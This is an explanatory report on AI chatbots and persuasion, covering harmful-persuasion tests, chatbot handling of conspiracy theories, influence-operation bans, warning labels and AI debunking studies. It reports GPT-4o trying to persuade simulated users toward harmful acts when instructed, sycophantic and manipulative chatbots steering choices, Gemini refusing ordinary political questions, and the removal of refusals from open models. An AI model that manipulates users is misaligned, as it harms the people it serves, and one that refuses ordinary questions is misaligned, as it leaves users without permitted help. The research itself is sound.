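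GPT-4o's refusals depended heavily on the form of the request. When Kowal and colleagues instructed it to persuade a simulated user to commit each of 100 harmful acts, it tried to do so for 59 of them. When they removed that instruction and had the user ask for help with the same acts, it refused all 100 times. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained it thoroughly on requests for help with harm and much less on requests to argue for harm.

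The scoring seems reliable enough to support that finding. Three researchers labeled a sample of messages and agreed with the judging model 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the harmful acts. With other judging models and a different simulated user, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the harmful acts ranged from 56% to 74%. A more serious limitation is that the persuader always has an explicit instruction. The test therefore shows how readily a model obeys a harmful instruction, but gives little evidence of whether it would manipulate someone unprompted. All the models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

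A low score on this test is not always good. A chatbot that agrees to persuade can help someone quit smoking, and arguing one side of a controversial issue is ordinary political speech. When o3 declined a controversial subject, it may have protected the user from manipulation or just refused to help with a debate speech. A truth constraint would avoid some of this overblocking because it lets the model argue either side.

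Whether a model refuses also depends on who runs it. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the most cautious models in this test, yet Hackenburg and colleagues made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't stop them from removing its refusals.

### How chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories

Most people who encounter a false claim through a chatbot have asked about it without telling the chatbot to persuade anyone. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond in this situation. In November 2024, the researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked seven chat systems (counting Grok's "Fun Mode" separately from its ordinary version) about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, including theories about chemtrails, the 9/11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The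 other four concerned events of the previous few months, such as the claim that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation and coded the answers on ten features, such as whether the chatbot countered the theory with facts or presented it as one reasonable view among several.

The chatbots usually identified conspiracy theories as such and countered them with facts. They countered the theories in 78% of answers to leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and in 73% of answers to neutral ones. Grok's Fun Mode did worst. It joked about serious claims and declined to say whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election. Asked about 9/11, it said it had debunked the "inside job" theory but then recommended websites that promote the theory.

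Google's Gemini failed in the opposite direction by giving a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on political topics, and suggesting Google Search instead. It probably declined about two in five questions. The researchers' reliability check covered 63 answers, about a tenth of the total, which implies around 90 questions per chatbot. Some of the people asking such questions will already half believe the theory. Refusing to answer gives them no false information, but it replaces counterspeech with restriction by withholding the correction that most of the other chatbots gave.

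FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers design guardrails selectively, taking the most care over racism and national traumas such as 9/11. Some of their results fit this conclusion. When a question blamed Israel for 9/11, even Fun Mode did not present the idea as a reasonable possibility. But an outside audit cannot distinguish deliberate guardrails from what a model learned in training, and two decades of published rebuttals of 9/11 theories could produce the same pattern. The chatbots did not always handle the newest theories worst, since they gave some of their firmest rebuttals to the hurricane claim, which was about a month old. They were all vaguest about the Kennedy assassination, perhaps because real questions about it remain open.

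The audit's models are now two years old, and X has since removed the Fun Mode button. A somewhat newer test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed the change to live web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to unreliable sites. If that is right, the earlier refusals prevented many wrong answers, along with some right ones.

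### Usage policies

A model can't determine from a request for an article critical of Ukraine whether a student or a foreign propaganda office will publish it. The developer can sometimes determine this from the account's history. Usage policies therefore cover purposes and patterns of use that a model can't identify from one request.

OpenAI forbids using its products for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and discouraging people from voting. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says the company still bans political advertisements on its platform, though it allows illustrations and social commentary.

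Anthropic's main rules on influence campaigns focus on deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since November 12, gathers previously scattered bans into a new section on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial. Customers may not hide who is behind a message, amplify content through fake accounts or posts, or build tools for such a campaign. Anthropic rewrote the rules after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also focused on deception. It barred misleading claims about democratic processes when users made them to deceive, and it allowed exceptions for purposes such as education and art.

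A candidate for a town council who uses ChatGPT to write hundreds of truthful, signed letters to voters is probably breaking OpenAI's rule, but she would not break Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns, because she isn't hiding anything. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, since staff don't have to decide whether a campaign is deceptive, but it takes a cheap tool away from small campaigns that can't afford a copywriter. Many of the experiments concerned policies such as rent control, not candidates or ballot measures. A chatbot that argued about such policies at scale might fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, though the ban on lobbying could cover some cases.

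OpenAI also used to treat persuasion as a reason to withhold a model. In 2023, its Preparedness Framework, the procedure for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, listed persuasion as one of four risks to measure. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" on any of the four after safeguards. GPT-4o scored at the border of "medium" on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its Model Spec, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities tracked by its own framework that September.

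OpenAI's change has some justification. Persuasiveness depends so much on post-training and prompting that a test before release can miss much of what a customer will later get out of the model. But nothing in the framework would now stop OpenAI from releasing a very persuasive model, and the company relies on catching misuse afterwards.

### Account bans and what they stopped

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

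The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with an invented head, Mia Clark. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the operators used ChatGPT for reports on wages, hiring and firing, and to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, an employee of the state water company appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

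The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators placed or syndicated nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and midsize outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

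OpenAI rates such campaigns on a six-point scale of how far their material spreads beyond its authors. Most score 1 or 2, but the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, and Johnson notes that OpenAI had not reported such high scores before. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a more typical case, a Chinese-language network that scored at the low end of 2. The network posted on several platforms, but there was little sign that real people shared its material. Its only account with a sizable following, of 17,000, had probably belonged to someone else. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign against American data centers that OpenAI traced to China and found had not spread meaningfully. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports relatively small audiences for a fake think tank based in Israel.

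The scale measures how much attention a story gets rather than how many people believe it. A fact-check or an official denial counts as a sign that the story has spread, so a rumor that a government refutes within the hour can score higher than one that thousands of people quietly accept. No published figure shows how many people believed that La Paz would lose its water.

AI text probably did not make the two October campaigns stand out. The Social Research Center's own staff wrote much of its material, and the Iranian articles reached readers through outlets that already had an audience. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The mass-produced comments, the part that depended most on AI, got almost no response. Closing a ChatGPT account makes such a campaign slower and more expensive, but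 leaves the front organization, its employees and its contacts with editors in place.

The bans also came late. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the operation had more than a year to publish. In March, some seven months before OpenAI's announcement, fact-checkers at Lupa Media in Ecuador had dealt with a false video about recruitment for the war in Ukraine. Counterspeech reached the public first there and in Bolivia. Counterspeech might have done more about the Iranian articles if OpenAI had named the outlets. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not name them, so readers can't tell which articles came from invented journalists.

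Operators whose accounts OpenAI closes can also switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor whose accounts the company had closed in 2024. OpenAI later linked the actor to a campaign on Anthropic's service, which was possible only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Nobody publishes such reports about people running open models on their own computers. Case reports don't cover mistaken closures, so it isn't clear how many ordinary customers have lost access because their work looked like propaganda.

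### Removal and reduced reach on platforms

The best studies of removal concern posts by people and predate today's chatbots. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter suddenly banned about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) examined what happened next in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation fell both among the banned users and among their followers who kept their own accounts. Many frequent sharers of misinformation whom Twitter had not banned also left the site.

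The researchers could not determine how large an effect the bans had, because the attack and the bans came within days of each other and some people may have stopped sharing stories about a stolen election because of the violence itself. The drop among followers is still good evidence that a mass ban also reduces sharing by people who weren't banned, since followers can't repost what they no longer see.

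Overall engagement with anti-vaccine content on Facebook did not fall after the company adopted a policy of removing vaccine misinformation. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared trends on pages and groups opposed to vaccines with trends on those in favor, before and after the policy began. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content and some pro-vaccine content. The anti-vaccine content that remained contained more misinformation, was more politically polarized, and was more likely to appear in people's feeds. The researchers blame Facebook's design, because its pages, groups and feeds give determined users several routes to the same audience.

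Twitter and Facebook may have had different results because they used different methods. Twitter cut thousands of accounts off from their followers at once, whereas Facebook mostly removed material piece by piece and left the community in place to replace it. AI further weakens Facebook's approach because a model can reword a deleted post in seconds. It can't build a loyal following nearly as fast, so banning established accounts should hold up better against AI.

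Some banned communities move to other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became much less active. In one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalization. Reddit's action shrank that forum's audience and probably left a more extreme group on a site where few outsiders would see and answer its posts.

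The biggest gap in removal is material that is accurate but misleading. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on how many Facebook users saw each of 13,206 links about vaccines, to estimate how the links had affected Americans' intentions to get vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced those intentions more per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt, such as accurate reports of a rare death soon after a vaccination, reached so many more people that their total effect was 46 times larger. A rule against false statements would not have covered them, and removing them would have meant deleting accurate news from mainstream papers.

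Large platforms have since cut back on judging whether posts are true. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID misinformation in November 2022, under Elon Musk, and restored many banned accounts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with a system modeled on Community Notes. The fact-checkers could not delete posts, but their ratings had led Facebook to show posts to fewer people, and that practice also ended. In September 2025 YouTube said it would offer creators it had banned under old rules on COVID and election misinformation a way to return.

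Meta has kept its rule against networks of fake accounts, and in May 2025 it reported removing networks from China, Iran and Romania. Like Anthropic's new section, the rule depends on who is speaking and whether they hide their identity, which a company can often establish without judging claims about immigration or vaccines. Neither rule would stop a chatbot that openly argues for one side and selects facts to support it.

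## Warnings and labels shown to users

A warning puts readers on their guard without removing or rebutting the message. It is one of the few measures that can address a chatbot that openly argues for one side and selects its facts. The idea comes from consumer research. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes the Persuasion Knowledge Model, under which people reinterpret a persuasion attempt once they recognize the tactic, and forewarning can prompt them to argue back. Platforms can afford to show a warning in every conversation because they don't have to pay fact-checkers.

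### The effect of a general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that models sometimes make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that models may emphasize one side of an issue. The notice did not mention which side the AI would take.

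In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which argued against their existing view using either facts or emotional appeals. Participants then answered four questions and chose which of two housing organizations should receive $100. On a 100-point scale combining these five responses, the warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.81 points.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The same warning reduced the change in their views by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A longer version, which also named the side the AI would argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points. Naming the side had no detectable additional effect, although an experiment of this size could have missed a further reduction of two or three points.

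Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. This figure depends on how the researchers combined the results. The average reduction in points was 2.06, or only about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which unwarned participants moved. The two calculations differ because they weight topics differently, and the AI moved people much more on some topics than on others.

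Some of those 8.42 points were probably not persuasion. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give a strong first answer tend to give a milder second one anyway. A warning can't remove that drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the raw numbers show. The evidence that the warning removed a substantial part of the effect is good, but the evidence that it removed half is weaker.

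Among people shown the warning, trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 relative to the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments covered only political topics, most of which have reasonable arguments on both sides, and the researchers measured opinions right after the conversation. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

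### Labels that only name the source

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compares a disclosure label with a warning in one experiment. A chatbot acting for a campaign argued for one of 60 policies in conversations with 1,500 British adults. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the policy, while those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points. A label of this kind would meet the EU's disclosure duty for chatbots.

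A third group saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were to change the reader's opinion, argue for a particular position and keep quiet about this aim. This group moved 6.3 points. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, but Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that readers may not need to know the AI's exact position.

Participants noticed the plain label, since almost 98% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the group without a label, said they had been talking to an AI.

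A label carries more information on a written message, where the source is less obvious, but it may still make little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the readers who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote it.

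The messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect much larger than two points. The researchers suggest that a logical message full of evidence persuades people regardless of who wrote it, which fits the success of fact-heavy chatbots in the larger experiments. But the label called the AI an "expert", which may have made readers more willing to listen, and a plainer label might have had a slightly larger effect.

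Earlier findings were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and other work that found little or no such effect. People can be persuaded by an argument they judge to be weak, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Sensed but Not Told* notes a similar gap in prior studies, where disclosure changed how people rated AI content more readily than whether they chose or shared it.

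### Why some warnings do little

Even a notice about the AI's aims can fail. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog. They randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants picked one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

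Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers told them beforehand that it would promote some products, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the group without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups took part about two weeks apart and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. But promotion had added 34 points over neutral placement. A notice that halved this effect, as the card did in the British experiment, would have removed about 17 points, which the study would almost certainly have detected.

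The content of the notice may partly explain why it failed. Participants were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the others or described them perfunctorily. A "Sponsored" label draws attention to praise for one book but doesn't show that the chatbot is underselling the other four. Salvi and colleagues think people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

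The kind of choice probably matters too. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep their earlier opinion, while a shopper with no favorite has to choose something. The researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest and shoppers had little to gain by avoiding them.

Keeping their existing opinions does not protect people from flattery, because a flattering AI agrees with those opinions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter and agree with users, in an experiment with 2,610 people. The more explicit banners disclosed this tendency. They slightly lowered trust in the AI but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. A notice that discloses the problem is therefore more promising than one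 that only identifies the source, but it may not reduce the AI's influence much.

### Alerts and checks during a conversation

An alert during a conversation can point to the reply that deserves suspicion. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five manipulative behaviors, such as flattery or favoring a brand. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that showed these behaviors at set points.

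Participants without any help followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who received alerts they could dismiss. At one point the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbor. Half of the unassisted group chose it, compared with 13% of those who received the alerts.

The benefit seemed to weaken when participants had to write a reply to each alert; they followed 63.0% of the suggestions. Those who were briefed on the five habits beforehand, but received no alerts, followed about 60%. Neither result differed significantly from having no help, but each group had only 30 people, and a larger study might well confirm the reduction from the briefing. The evidence that timing matters is therefore thin, particularly since the warning in Orchinik and Rand's study worked even though participants read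 it before the conversation.

The detector also made mistakes, averaging about four alerts per person on replies with no planned manipulation in the group with dismissable alerts. False alarms could turn people away from good advice, but the figures for following suggestions cover only manipulative ones, so they don't show whether this happened. Participants could also flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the alerts did not detectably raise the rate of flagging manipulative messages.

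A verification tool lets the user check a particular answer. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried a health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them were required to use it.

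McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of participants checked the information when they had the option. Those who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the difference between them and the others probably overstates the button's effect. The tool is closer to counterspeech than to a warning because it gives the user evidence about the claim itself.

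### Whether warnings make people more discerning

Resisting an AI helps only when the AI is wrong or misleading. A warning can reduce persuasion without improving discernment, which means accepting accurate claims more readily than inaccurate ones. Suppose one chatbot moves a person's belief 10 points toward a falsehood and another later moves it 10 points back. A warning that halves both effects leaves the person where they would have been without it. If most of the AI they talk to is honest, the warning does more harm than good, because it also makes debunking conversations less effective.

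Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on accurate or beneficial persuasion, which they leave to future work. Their finding on trust is only mildly reassuring, since people can keep trusting AI in general while discounting every argument it makes. The British experiment is more worrying because disclosing the chatbot's aims halved its effect even though nearly all of its claims passed the accuracy check. Some caution toward a one-sided case is reasonable, but most of the reduction can't have come from people noticing falsehoods. A general warning also leaves people to spot false claims themselves, which participants in the contests with debaters and canvassers could barely do.

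Longer training looks slightly more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model and learning how developers train one. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or recommended hotels. Across the three scenarios, their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of a control group that had watched a video on the history of AI.

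The researchers acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, since the training also reduced donations to charity. There were some hints of discernment among people who agreed to pay, in that trained participants gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the chatbot with no cause. But the experiment had only 274 participants, no real money changed hands, and comparing only those who agreed to pay is unreliable because the training affected who agreed.

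People can become more discerning when they know what to look for. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect fake images without making them doubt real ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 33 experiments in which practice with manipulation tactics improved discernment without general distrust. Those experiments mostly used fixed content such as posts and headlines. A misleading statistic in a chat has no visual flaw, such as a badly drawn hand, that users could learn to spot.

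A more specific warning might do less damage to honest AI, but it can still make people trust AI assistants in general less. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics, which reduced the chatbot's influence and made people doubt its intentions. After the researchers explained the experiment, belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface than among those who had not.

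Limiting warnings to chatbots that set out to persuade would still affect honest corrections. A health ministry's chatbot for correcting vaccine myths is also instructed to change people's minds, and its notice would have to disclose those instructions. In the British experiment, that kind of notice made people rate the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. An operator who lied about a chatbot's purpose would avoid those reactions unless someone audited the notice.

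## How much debunking conversations change beliefs

Debunking conversations give people evidence about one claim, whereas warnings make them more cautious about anything an AI tells them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the best-known test of such conversations, found that an exchange of about eight minutes lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, alerted readers to errors in the study's data. The researchers have since posted corrected data with much the same result. Experiments on other beliefs have found reductions of about 7 to 13 belief points.

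### What happens in a session

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had convinced them. Someone might write, for example, that the CIA killed John F. Kennedy and that a lone gunman could not have fired all the shots. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence stating the focal belief, the one belief that the AI would later discuss. The participant then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain.

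Before the conversation, the researchers excluded anyone who had not described a real conspiracy theory, who rated the sentence below 50, or who said the AI had misunderstood their view. In the first experiment, this left 72% of the 1,055 Americans who answered the opening questions.

The researchers randomly assigned 60% of these people to a debunking conversation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. The conversation opened with the person's written reasons and ran for three rounds. The model could not search the web, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40%, the control group, had a conversation of the same length with the same AI about American health care, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI,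 and all rated the same sentence again at the end.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. Relative to its starting level, belief fell 21% in the first experiment's debunking group and 19% in the second's, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups.

The second experiment also fixed two weaknesses of the first. Participants in the first had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which may have suggested answers to them, and they could paste in answers written by another AI. Costello and colleagues removed the list and blocked pasting. The effect was smaller, although the margins of error overlap. In a supplementary experiment using a survey panel known for inattentive participants, belief still fell by 11 points.

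These effects look much larger than those of earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs. A pooled analysis of 273 earlier results found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), while the first experiment's effect was 1.15. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Everyone in the experiment had to start at 50 or above, which narrowed the spread of starting scores and made any change look larger relative to it. The figures in points are therefore safer to use.

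The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and after two months. Belief in the theory they had discussed had changed by less than one point on average since the end of the conversation. Such a lasting effect is unusual. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, people kept only about two-fifths of the effect on their political views after a month. The difference may be that people keep hearing both sides of a political argument but seldom hear a conspiracy theory defended once they stop looking for it.

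Participants who dropped out of the study might have returned to their old beliefs. When the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had done so, the effect was still 12.7 points. But they counted only 14% of participants as missing, whereas nearly a third had dropped out by two months.

### Effects on other beliefs and on behavior

The conversations also reduced belief in theories the AI had not discussed. Across the 15 well-known theories in the first experiment, excluding any that matched the participant's focal belief, average belief fell by about 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Many participants had never believed most of these theories, so their average belief had little room to fall. Belief in the theories that participants did accept at the start fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. A gap of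 5.3 points between the groups remained after two months.

It is harder to say whether anyone behaved differently, because the evidence here is participants' stated intentions. In the second experiment, participants who had a debunking conversation said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not clearly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but few people had wanted to do that in the first place.

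The researchers tried to measure real behavior by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asking the person to sign it. The attempt failed because many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. One participant who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition demanding more openness about aliens. When other people rated 404 of the petitions, they judged only 49% to be against the theory, and the researchers discarded the results.

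### How accurate the AI was

A professional fact-checker checked all 128 claims that the AI made in example conversations about the 11 most common types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no political slant. When chatbots argued about British politics, only about 81% of their claims were rated accurate.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Investigators and journalists have spent decades on the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings, so a model trained on their work has plenty of accurate material to use. It has less for an argument about next year's housing policy. The check was also small. One person rated claims from a handful of conversations the researchers had picked as representative, so the result doesn't rule out an error rate of a few percent across thousands of conversations.

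Some conspiracy theories are true, and an AI instructed to argue against whatever a person believes could talk them out of a fact. About 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. Their belief did not fall, a statistically significant difference from the other participants. This is encouraging, but the group was perhaps two dozen people, and the margin of error for their change ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. AI does not always move people toward the truth, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), models instructed to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them.

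### The errors and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the publisher of *Science* awards. Four months later the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that a journal attaches to a paper, without retracting it, while looking into a problem.

Phelan (2026), in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two problems that together made it hard for outsiders to reproduce some of the paper's figures. The screening rules described in the paper did not match those in the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had reported the problems to the journal the month before. Costello said none of the findings or conclusions would change.

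The original paper may show a sign of the screening problem. It reports 1,553 participants in the second experiment, but its counts of men, women and others add up to only 1,407. Removing the 9.4% who said the AI had summarized their view wrongly would leave almost exactly 1,407, and the paper says the researchers had removed those people.

On September 29, 2026, the researchers posted the corrected data in *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the study's entry in a public archive. The number of participants who passed screening fell from 774 to 748 in the first experiment and from 1,553 to 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief before and after the conversation. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%, and the summary still describes the effect as lasting two months.

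Losing 13% of the second experiment's participants is a substantial change, so it is reassuring that the main result barely moved. The archive's summary gives no new figures in points, so the 16.8 and 12.3 above are the original estimates, as are the results on other beliefs and on intentions. The fact-checker's rating should be unaffected, because it concerned what the AI wrote, not how participants answered.

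*Science* said in June that it was evaluating the corrected analysis, which Costello and colleagues reported as matching the original in direction, statistical significance and size. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the journal had finished its evaluation or published a formal correction. The researchers have made public their code and the data needed to rebuild the analysis, so readers can check it themselves.

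New experiments are better evidence than a reanalysis, which can only show that the original calculations are correct. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so his account is stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. His account is still valuable because Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the original study, also worked on most of the published extensions.

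### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Theories about secret Jewish power are centuries old and often go together with prejudice, which might make them especially resistant to facts. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. These included claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated. About half of the people who took the opening survey believed at least one of the theories.

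The researchers compared debunking by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two alternatives. One group talked with Claude about working from home. Another did the same and then read a message telling them, without evidence, that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points (16% of the starting level) compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 9.3 points compared with the message. The message alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points. The gap between the message and the debunking conversation makes it unlikely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The message made the researchers' views just as plain, so in that case it should have worked about as well as the conversation.

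Debunking raised participants' attitudes toward Jews, also rated from 0 to 100, by about one point overall, which is within the margin of error. Most participants had rated Jews at 50 or above at the start, despite believing an antisemitic theory. Among the 266 who had rated them lower, attitudes improved by 7.3 points, a 25% increase from their starting level. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect depended on initial attitudes, rather than looking for subgroups afterward, but this group is fairly small.

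About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again, and the researchers estimated that 49% of the immediate change in belief remained. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up, so the group kept 80% of its initial drop. The two percentages differ mainly because belief in the control group had also fallen by the follow-up. Some of the debunking group's lasting drop would probably have happened without the debunking, so the 80% figure overstates how much of the debunking's effect lasted.

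Among people who had disliked Jews, the researchers estimated that 53% of the change in attitudes remained. This estimate relates each person's early change to their later change and doesn't directly compare the randomly assigned groups. When the researchers compared those groups, the effect on belief persisted, but the effect on attitudes was no longer statistically significant. The lasting reduction in prejudice is therefore promising but needs testing in a larger study.

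Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied another belief tied to identity. In two experiments before the 2024 presidential election, an AI fact-checked claims of fraud in the 2020 election in conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. These conversations lowered confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong.

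### Beliefs about events still unfolding

All of these theories were familiar, with published rebuttals that a model could have learned. A rumor about something that happened last week is harder to debunk. Such rumors also matter more for the choice between counterspeech and restriction, since a common complaint about counterspeech is that it comes too late.

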